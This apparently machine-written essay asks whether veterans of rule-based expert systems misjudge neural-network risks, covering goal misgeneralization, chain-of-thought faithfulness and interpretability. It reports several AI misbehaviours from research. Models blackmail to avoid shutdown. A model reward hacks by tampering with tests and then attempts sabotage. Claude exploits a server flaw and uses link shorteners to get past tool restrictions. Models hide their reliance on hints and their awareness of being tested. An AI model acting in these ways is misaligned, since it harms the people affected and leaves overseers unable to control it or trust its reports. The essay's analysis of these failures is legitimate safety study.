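# How experience with rule-based expert systems shapes judgments about the risks of neural networks

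## Expert systems, neural networks and the claim about their builders

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules. People write the rules, usually after interviewing specialists such as doctors or engineers. Expert systems are the best-known product of symbolic AI, the research tradition that builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. In the 1980s, many people in computing thought they were the future of the field. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit data. Many researchers and engineers who now give opinions on neural networks learned their trade on expert systems. The carry-over claim is that this experience makes people systematically misjudge the risks of neural networks.

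### Rules and weights

An expert system has two parts. The rule base holds what the specialists know, and the inference engine is a general procedure that applies the rules to the facts of a case. Suppose a waterworks wants a program to diagnose faulty pumps, and one of its engineers supplies these rules:

1. If the motor is running and no water comes out, then the pump is not moving water.
2. If the pump is not moving water and the inlet pressure is near zero, then the inlet is blocked.
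3. If the inlet is blocked, then stop the motor and clean the filter.

An operator enters that the motor is running, no water is coming out and the inlet pressure is near zero. The engine matches the first two facts to rule 1 and adds the rule's conclusion to the list of facts. That conclusion and the pressure reading satisfy rule 2, whose conclusion satisfies rule 3, and the program prints the advice to stop the motor and clean the filter. Engineers call this forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward by starting from a possible conclusion ("the inlet is blocked"), finding the rule that would establish it and prompting the operator for any missing facts. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used backward chaining, while XCON, which configured computer orders, used forward chaining.

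An operator who doubts the advice can call up the rule trace, the list of rules the program applied. If the advice was wrong because the pressure gauge had failed, the engineer can see that rule 2 depends on the gauge and add a condition to it. A program of three rules is highly legible, which means that a person can easily read its parts and tell from them what it will do and why.

A neural network for the same pump contains no such sentences. Its inputs are numbers, for instance motor current (x1), flow (x2) and inlet pressure (x3). Each node of the network, or "neuron", multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

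output = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + b)

The weights w1 to w3 and the extra number b are adjustable. Nodes stand in layers, each layer feeding the next, and the last might give the probability that the inlet is blocked. The weights start out random. The waterworks then runs its records of past faults through the network, and after each batch the training procedure measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

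new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

In a learned model, such as a neural network, nobody decides what any one weight should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. No programmer codes any of these features.

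*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) quotes a description of the older, symbolic approach to AI by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of neural networks. They write that it "views sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence" and applies hand-designed rules to hand-designed symbolic expressions. Some on the symbolic side disagree, including Ashok Goel, a computer scientist who was a doctoral student in 1986, when the previous round of this argument broke out. Goel thinks the labels are misleading, and says the symbolic school is committed to using knowledge in reasoning, while its rivals are committed to learning from large amounts of data with little prior knowledge. Goel complains that each side attacks a caricature of the other, and one of the caricatures is the 1980s expert system. This complaint is relevant to who counts as a veteran of symbolic AI, because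 the term covers researchers whose formative work was on rule-based, logical or planning systems, mostly before about 1995, and some of them never built an expert system.

### From rules to learning

Neural networks are as old as AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine with a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that a machine with a single layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the time AI entered mainstream computer science teaching in the 1980s, and that the approaches dominant since the 1960s owed nothing to statistics or probability.

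Expert systems grew out of work that began at Stanford in the 1960s, and they boomed in the 1980s with heavy government funding. Popular histories often describe an earlier "AI winter" in the 1970s, but Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* disputes this and places the real one in the late 1980s, when the expert-systems bubble burst. Start-ups lost their funding, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Companies kept using encoded rules to automate their procedures but called the result "business logic", so people still learn to build rule-based programs.

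Probabilistic methods were the first to replace expert systems in research. Judea Pearl, who had started out as a specialist in heuristic search, published a book in 1988 on Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to observations and update them as data arrive. Human experts still defined the relationships in such a network, so it could support a conclusion with a chain of meaningful steps. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM moved further from rules by training speech-recognition models on huge collections of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By about 1992, statistical methods of parsing sentences had displaced hand-written grammars. MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019) found that the largest trend in the research literature was a shift from knowledge-based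 systems to machine learning by the early 2000s.

Neural networks came back slowly. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized back-propagation, a way to work out how each weight in a many-layered network contributes to the error. Bell Labs used networks to read handwritten digits, and its software went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Yet the standard AI textbook of the time, first published in 1995, gave neural networks one chapter out of 27. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts that neural networks did not pull far ahead of symbolic systems until the early 2010s. It also describes a surge of interest, since about 2021, in combining the two.

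This history makes the carry-over claim harder to test. Someone who finished a doctorate on logic programming in 1985 may have worked on Bayesian networks in the 1990s and on deep learning in the past decade. Their early training would then be one of several influences on their views, and perhaps not the strongest.

### Opacity, emergent behaviour and goal misgeneralization

The claim concerns three features of learned models. One of them is opacity, which means that anyone with access to a model can see its numbers but cannot tell what they do by reading them. The engineer at the waterworks could print out every weight in the pump network and still not find where it represents a blocked inlet. Opacity comes in degrees, and researchers are working to reduce it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

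Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody programmed or directly trained for and that is hard to predict from the system's parts. One example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected in testing.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate it with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They showed Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. When they entered 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal "ask something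 first, then answer", which had matched the intended goal in every example.

Goal misgeneralization resembles two other kinds of failure. One is specification gaming, in which the system hits the target its designers set but the target itself was wrong, whereas in goal misgeneralization the target was right. The other is a failure of capability, in which the system stops working sensibly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, including one in which a game-playing agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they argue that misgeneralized goals may be more dangerous than failures of capability, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

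Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that researchers could not yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal, and that they often had trouble telling such cases from failures of capability. A veteran who doubts that Gopher "had a goal" is therefore not making an obvious mistake.

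In the carry-over claim, "risk" means harm from a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) instead defines "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which includes losses from a sound model that someone misuses. The guidance excludes generative AI and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it does not cover most of the systems at issue here.

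### The carry-over claim in three versions

People who make the claim do not always mean the same thing by it, and the different meanings call for different evidence.

According to the understatement version, veterans expect software to be controllable and so think learned models are safer than they are. When an expert system gives bad advice, someone finds the rule responsible and edits it. A person who has worked this way for twenty years may assume that a neural network's makers can do the same. *AI Is Not Software* warns of a similar confusion among people in general. It argues that AI runs on software but is a different type of thing, and that people probably need new intuitions about it. If the understatement version is right, veterans should give lower probabilities to unintended behaviour than comparable colleagues do, and events should turn out worse than the veterans forecast.

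The overstatement version makes the opposite claim, that experience with expert systems leads people to exaggerate the risks of neural networks. People used to reading a rule trace may distrust any model they cannot read, and so reject learned models that work reliably. Goel offers slight support for this premise. In both the late 1980s and the early 2020s, calls for techniques to explain opaque networks came mostly from the symbolic camp. But Goel suspects that the camp made these calls partly because they helped it argue for knowledge and inference. If so, they are weak evidence of fear. The overstatement version predicts that veterans of expert systems will forecast more failures than occur, especially for models that are opaque but well tested.

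The misplacement version of the claim is that veterans worry about as much as they should, but about the wrong failures. The faults of a rule base are wrong, missing or conflicting rules. Someone trained to look for these will check whether the designers specified the task correctly, but goal misgeneralization can occur even when they did. To test this version, researchers would have to ask people which failures they expect, rather than how worried they are, and compare the answers with the failures that follow.

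Unless a critic specifies in advance whether experience with expert systems leads people to understate or overstate the risk, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because a calm veteran seems to confirm one version and an alarmed veteran the other. Averages can also mislead, since the mean forecast may look excellent even if half of all veterans understate the risk and half overstate it. Experience may instead improve judgment. In *Implications for AI Research*, for example, Senator draws lessons from the boom and bust of expert systems for the present boom in language models.

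### When a judgment counts as mistaken

Disagreement with the majority, or with AI safety researchers, does not make a judgment wrong. Showing that veterans misjudge the risk requires an outcome to compare their judgments with. Showing that their training is responsible also requires a group with different training that judged the same question at about the same time and was more accurate. If both groups were wrong by the same margin, the error came from the difficulty of the question, not from experience with symbolic AI.

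The first half of this standard has a counterpart in banking. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve recommends evaluating that judgment by comparing the model's outputs with real-world results. A common measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Suppose veterans give each of ten possible failures a 10% chance, a comparison group gives each 40%, and three of the ten occur. The veterans score 0.25 and the others 0.22. Had only two occurred, the scores would be 0.17 and 0.20, and the veterans would have done better. Even when two groups' estimates differ fourfold, a single event can change which group scores better, so a handful of famous predictions is weak evidence of whose judgment is more accurate.

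Judgments about the gravest risks cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the evidence on dangers from future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A weaker test is to examine the reasons people give. Someone who expects no trouble because "the programmers can always delete the bad line" is relying on a false premise about how learned models work, though their conclusion may still be right.

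The comparison group is harder to find, because training in symbolic AI is correlated with age, seniority and workplace. A person who finished a doctorate at 27 in 1990 is now about 63, and older people may judge new technology differently whatever they studied. Veterans are also senior, and their reputations rest on positions they have published. Workplace matters too, since a professor and an employee of an AI company see different data and have different things to lose. One could compare veterans with neural-network researchers of the same age, but that group is small because computer science departments had largely excluded the subject. Younger engineers who build business-rule systems would make a useful second comparison, because they share the veterans' training.

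Self-selection is the hardest difficulty to resolve. People who like proofs and explicit reasons may choose symbolic AI for that reason, and would distrust neural networks even if they had never written a rule. *Between the Booms* describes a member of Manchester University's AI group in 1994 who had trained in philosophy at Princeton and was so committed to formal logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". The group's neural-network specialists had come from electrical engineering and physics. Princeton may have given him that conviction, or he may have gone there because he already had it. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, and found two widely separated clusters. Communities that far apart will differ in many ways besides what they were taught.

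Chance sometimes helps determine which kind of AI people are trained in. Students who entered the Manchester programme one year after the Communications of the ACM columnist met neural networks in their ordinary second-year AI courses. Students in neighbouring years are almost the same age, share a department and probably enrolled for similar reasons, so a difference in their later judgments would be better evidence about the effect of training than any contrast between famous opponents.

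The available evidence is mostly of other kinds. Theoretical argument can show which habits from rule-based work would mislead someone about a neural network, but not whether anyone still has those habits. The engineering record shows what builders of expert systems experienced, including how easy their programs were to understand and control in practice. Testimony and public debates give the views of prominent veterans in their own words, but these people were selected for being well known. Surveys cover many more people and can reveal differences between groups, provided that they include questions about training and not only about age or job title. Experiments can randomly assign people to different explanations or systems, though hardly to different careers. Past decisions and forecasts are the only kind of evidence that can be checked against outcomes, and they cover only questions whose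 answers are already known.

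## Which habits of thought from rule-based systems fail for neural networks

Programmers who work on rule-based systems for years form expectations about where to look for a fault, how to repair it and how much of the program the repair will affect. The theoretical case for the carry-over claim is that these expectations are sound for rules but not for neural networks, so a programmer who kept them would misjudge a network even when they had the right facts about it.

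*AI Is Not Software* makes a version of this case for general readers. Programmers normally first decide what a program should do, then write tests for each part and treat any failed test as proof that the code needs correcting. Developers of a generative model have no such specification. They test the finished model on benchmarks, often ones designed for people, and expect some wrong answers. To change its behaviour, they usually train it further or reword the prompts. The essay is about software in general, but rule bases fit its description better than most programs do, so people who built expert systems probably learned these expectations more thoroughly than other programmers did.

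Five habits of thought from rule-based systems fail for neural networks. People expect a fault to have a specific location, and they expect fixing it to leave the rest of the system's behavior unchanged. They assume that the explanation a system displays describes what caused its output. They also assume that a program will do only what someone programmed it to do, and that its goal is the one its designers specified.

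### A fault has a location

In an expert system with strict rules, a conclusion must be true if every rule in the chain and every fact the operator entered is true. So when the waterworks' pump program wrongly reports a blocked inlet, at least one rule or reading in the trace is false, and the engineer has only a short list to check. The guarantee is weaker for programs such as MYCIN, whose rules carried degrees of certainty, because a chain of individually reasonable rules can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

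An engineer can't trace a neural network's wrong answer to a short list of rules and check each one, because the network computes its answers from weights, and a single weight is neither true nor false. The weights were learned from training data, so the engineer could look for the fault there, but there is too much text for anyone to read. FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, holds about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to finish it.

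Developers can use software to find and delete training examples that display an unwanted trait, but this often works poorly. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied such filtering at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They looked at supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on sample responses, often written by another model called the teacher. A version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned only in this way showed three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's responses removed the date confusion and the blackmail, although deleting the same prompts did not.

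The researchers concluded that both traits came largely from the teacher, but they could not identify which examples passed the traits on or what in those examples was responsible. Some examples may have shown the trait too mildly for a filter to notice. Another possible explanation is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text is unrelated to the trait. The post is an informal update on a few traits in one family of models, but it tests the habit directly, because the researchers looked for the faulty data and could not find it. It also shows that the habit is not wholly mistaken, since they traced the traits to the teacher and developers can choose a different one. Identifying a teacher is still much less specific than identifying a rule.

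### A fix stays local

A rule acts only when its conditions match the case, so whoever writes the conditions decides which cases a correction affects. A training step in a neural network has no such conditions and changes weights that other cases also depend on, so correcting one case can change the output for others.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose a clinic uses one to decide which patients a doctor should see urgently:

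score = 0.6·fever + 0.3·cough − 0.2·asthma

Each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the clinic flags any score above 0.5. A patient with a cough and asthma scores 0.1, gets no flag and turns out to be seriously ill. The developers run one training step on this patient, with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.5. If they measure the error as half the squared gap between target and score, the step changes each weight as follows:

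change = step size × (target − score) × input = 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45

The cough weight rises to 0.75 and the asthma weight to 0.25. The fever weight stays the same because the patient had no fever. An engineer with a rule base would instead have added "if cough and asthma, then flag". The two repairs treat other patients differently:

| Symptoms | Before | After the training step | After adding the rule instead |
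|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and asthma | 0.1, not flagged | 1.0, flagged | Flagged |
| Cough only | 0.3, not flagged | 0.75, flagged | Not flagged |
| Fever and asthma | 0.4, not flagged | 0.85, flagged | Not flagged |
| Asthma only | −0.2, not flagged | 0.25, not flagged | Not flagged |
| Fever only | 0.6, flagged | 0.6, flagged | Flagged |

Further training cannot give this neuron the effect of the added rule. It needs a negative asthma weight to flag a fever but not a fever with asthma, and a cough weight of 0.5 or less to leave a plain cough unflagged. These weights add up to less than 0.5, so the neuron can never flag a patient with both cough and asthma. A network with more layers can avoid this problem if one of its inner neurons comes to respond to the combination. But the training procedure determines whether that happens, and the developers find out by testing the network on other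 patients.

The spread is also useful. People use neural networks because a lesson from one patient carries over to similar patients whom nobody described in advance. But developers cannot write a rule that sets which patients the network treats as similar.

A correction to a neural network can also affect its behaviour less broadly than its developers hoped. Earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic generated many similar scenarios, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They fine-tuned the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour on three test scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage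 and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the transcripts also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 1%, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits of other situations. Someone used to rule-based systems would take the drop as a sign that the fault had almost gone. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it. They had better results with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, although these looked quite unlike the test. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test scores as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases,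 and the model also did better on the wider audit. The researchers found this fix by trying many datasets, and they write that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

A veteran of rule-based systems would be wrong to assume that every correction to a neural network breaks something else. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without supervision on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and trained models to do better on several public benchmarks for each. It found fixes for all ten that did not reduce the models' general capabilities. But better scores on the target benchmarks don't settle whether the improvement holds elsewhere, which is the question Kutasov and colleagues raised.

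Deleting knowledge from a neural network is harder than deleting a rule from an expert system, where the engineer knows that the rule is gone. Developers who want a language model to lose dangerous knowledge can use "unlearning" methods, which train the model to behave as if it had forgotten certain texts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained with these methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

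### The explanation shown is the cause

An inference engine produces a rule trace by recording each rule as it applies it. An engineer can check the trace by deleting one of the listed rules and running the case again. The conclusion disappears unless another chain of rules leads to it.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like a trace, but the model generates it one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that procedure makes it list the factors that determined the answer. The model may list them anyway, and researchers have measured how often it does.

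In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation could not be assumed to be complete. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make models rely on such hints more. The models' written reasoning still mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

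Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and this rate depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. The rate was lower for some kinds of hint, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that reported someone else's opinion. No single figure therefore describes how far a reader can trust a chain of thought.

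It also matters which part of the output people read, because many products show users the final answer without the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A safety team that reads the reasoning would notice far more than a customer who reads only the answer. However, the study counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

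Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A network's computation runs through a very large number of parts at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They first reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80% of the explanations from three small models failed the hint test. They then applied other tests to the failures, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the text had affected the answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also sampled more explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it came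 close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made almost no difference.

These results count against dismissing chains of thought altogether, but they do not justify reading them as logs. An expert system's trace names the rule that fired, so there is no need to draw 16 traces in the hope that one of them does. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that an unmentioned hint might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so that no single step contains the error. Researchers test for this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing how the spread of answers shifts. A veteran of rule-based systems who reads a chain of thought as a log will be too confident, but discarding it because it is not a log loses useful evidence. As Young notes, other researchers argue that the text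 can reveal dangerous behaviour without being an exact record.

### What was not written will not happen

An expert system can reach only the conclusions that appear in its rules. Every output of the pump program would fit in a short list. Larger rule bases combine rules in unforeseen ways, but the engine still cannot recommend an action that no rule contains.

Training does not limit a neural network to methods its developer considered. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a result, and training strengthens whatever methods produced it. When the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps, it can issue nearly any command those tools accept.

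Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives four examples from tests and staff use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. These examples show that models can take actions nobody wrote into them, but not how often this happens. The link-shortening case is especially relevant to people trained on rule-based systems, because someone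 had written a restriction and the model reached the pages in a way the restriction did not cover.

Specification gaming in reinforcement learning is called reward hacking. In a typical case, a coding model tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that the damage can spread beyond coding. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Other researchers had seen a similar spread in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. A veteran of rule-based systems could accept that reward hacking happens and still not expect this spread. By analogy with the clinic's neuron, it may happen because a training step that makes cheating more likely also changes weights that the model uses for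 other things, but this mechanism has not been established.

Safety training does not reliably limit the harmful behaviour that arises in reinforcement learning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that it can reduce or increase this behaviour, depending on how developers design the tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

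### The goal is the one written down

In a backward-chaining expert system, the goal is an entry in the program, such as "the inlet is blocked", so the system pursues the wrong goal only if someone typed in the wrong one.

Developers of a learned model also write down an objective, but they use it to score behaviour during training. The finished model consists of weights that scored well, and many different sets of weights can get the same score. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a simple video game, CoinRun, in levels where the coin always lay at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

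Simple arithmetic shows how this can come about. Suppose an agent chooses its direction from two signals. One is the direction of the coin, which is +1 for right and −1 for left. The other is the direction of the end of the level, a more conspicuous feature on the screen, which is +2 for right. The agent runs right when this sum is positive:

output = w1·coin + w2·end

Both weights start at 0, and training pushes the output towards 1 on levels where the coin and the end both lie to the right. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so w2 grows twice as fast as w1. Training stops when w1 is 0.2 and w2 is 0.4, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. If the coin is then moved to the left of the agent, the output is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.6. This is still positive, so the agent runs right, away from the coin.

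The reward in this example was correct on every training level, so a reviewer checking it line by line would have found nothing to change. The example is the clearest theoretical support for the misplacement version of the carry-over claim. The designers could have scattered the coins during training, but only if they had noticed that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were indistinguishable in their levels. Designers would have far more such coincidences to look for in a language model's training data than in a game, which has few.

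More recent work shows the same ambiguity in language models, which can learn different values from the same examples. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave two sets of models different written accounts of the values behind a taste in cheese, then fine-tuned all of them on identical examples of that taste. Each set then showed the values from its own account in unrelated areas such as literature, transport and art.

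A written goal can change what a neural network does when it is used as training material, but the result still has to be measured. Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its models, in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut one model's rate of blackmail in the test scenario from 65% to 19%. The constitution itself says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. Kutasov and colleagues observed one such gap when answers to "what does Claude think" differed from answers to "what do you think", and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

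### Ordinary software breaks some of these rules too

One reply is that the five habits only ever suited small, tidy programs. If two parts of a program run at the same time, a failure may depend on which finishes first, and an engineer can read every line without finding a wrong one. Even the clinic's added rule can affect more than it was meant to. If the rule base already contains "if flagged, then cancel the patient's operation", the correction also cancels operations. Some rule bases grew until their own builders could no longer follow them. People who worked on such systems may have unlearned these habits long before neural networks became popular again.

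The reply is convincing on local fixes and unforeseen behaviour, where it shows that rules and networks differ in degree. It is weaker on locating faults. An engineer with enough patience can trace a failed run of a conventional program from start to finish through instructions that people wrote for a reason. The engineer can also trace a neural network's run, multiplication by multiplication, but no step corresponds to a reason that someone had.

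A commenter on *AI Is Not Software* objects that systems engineers have never needed perfect parts. They estimate how often each part fails and add spares until the whole is reliable enough. The Tesla Cybertruck, for example, has two front steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. The commenter would treat a neural network as one more imperfect part. Ordinary software around it would check the model's measured confidence and whether the current situation resembles the training data. When the risk is high, the software would hand control to something simpler, such as a routine that stops the robot. The essay's author agrees that such methods are useful, but argues that engineers who apply them must start from the fact that neural networks fail differently.

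If each of two steering motors fails on one drive in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one drive in a million. Two copies of the same network have the same weights and make the same mistake on the same input, so the second copy adds no protection against that mistake. Networks trained separately on similar data may also share errors. Containing the model with the surrounding software is a better safeguard, particularly if the model can only steer or brake. It works less well for an agent with a web browser. Claude, for example, has used link shorteners to get past a tool's limits. A veteran who trusts containment is therefore relying on a real engineering method, but how well it works depends on how many actions the model can take.

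### What researchers can read inside networks

The other main reply is that networks are becoming easier to read. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its behaviour. If they succeed, the habits of the rule-based era might become sound again.

Neurons may be better units for explaining language models than researchers long thought. The older view was that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who audited the open model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main job, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes the idea as a working hypothesis, and its most optimistic form, that neurons could supply most of what interpretability needs, as highly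 speculative. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not amount to a rule trace, because most of a network's behaviour comes from neurons acting together. Other methods therefore look at the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Anthropic researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens to read concepts from the middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as a preliminary result, an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning.

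*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns activations into sentences. The method uses two copies of a model. One converts a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. Nobody programmed that behaviour and the model's own text did not reveal it, so the method addresses two of the five habits. Because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, the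 researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

A rule trace needs no such confirmation, and the leading teams have moved away from trying to produce its equivalent for a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with measurable results. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and finding the causes of unwanted actions after the fact.

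Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, so developers need to investigate their models now. Chains of thought may also become less informative. Anthropic found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers in late 2026 can read more from a network's internal numbers than they could a few years ago, but the chain of thought, which is the explanation most like a rule trace, may be getting less reliable.

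## What working expert systems taught the people who built them

The carry-over claim rests on the assumption that people who built expert systems could read them. A program of three rules is easy to read, but working systems had hundreds or thousands, and several of their builders recorded what happened when they tried to explain, teach or change them. If these systems were hard to read, building them may have made people more cautious about legibility, not more confident in it.

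### How MYCIN reached and explained a diagnosis

Stanford researchers started MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. A doctor often has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to reason from incomplete evidence. *Details of the Consultation System* puts the original rule base at 200 rules, and *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) says it grew to about 500.

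RULE036, a typical rule, concludes with a strength of 0.6 that an organism is *Bacteroides* if it is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen, and tests negative on the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad classes. Programmers stored the rule as a line of code, and because nearly all rules used the same few functions, MYCIN could translate any of them into English.

MYCIN chains backward, from a goal such as the organism's identity to the rules that could establish it. If it reaches RULE036 before establishing whether the organism is anaerobic, that question becomes a new goal with its own list of rules. If those rules don't settle it, MYCIN prompts the doctor for the answer. If the doctor doesn't know, MYCIN skips RULE036 and tries the next rule.

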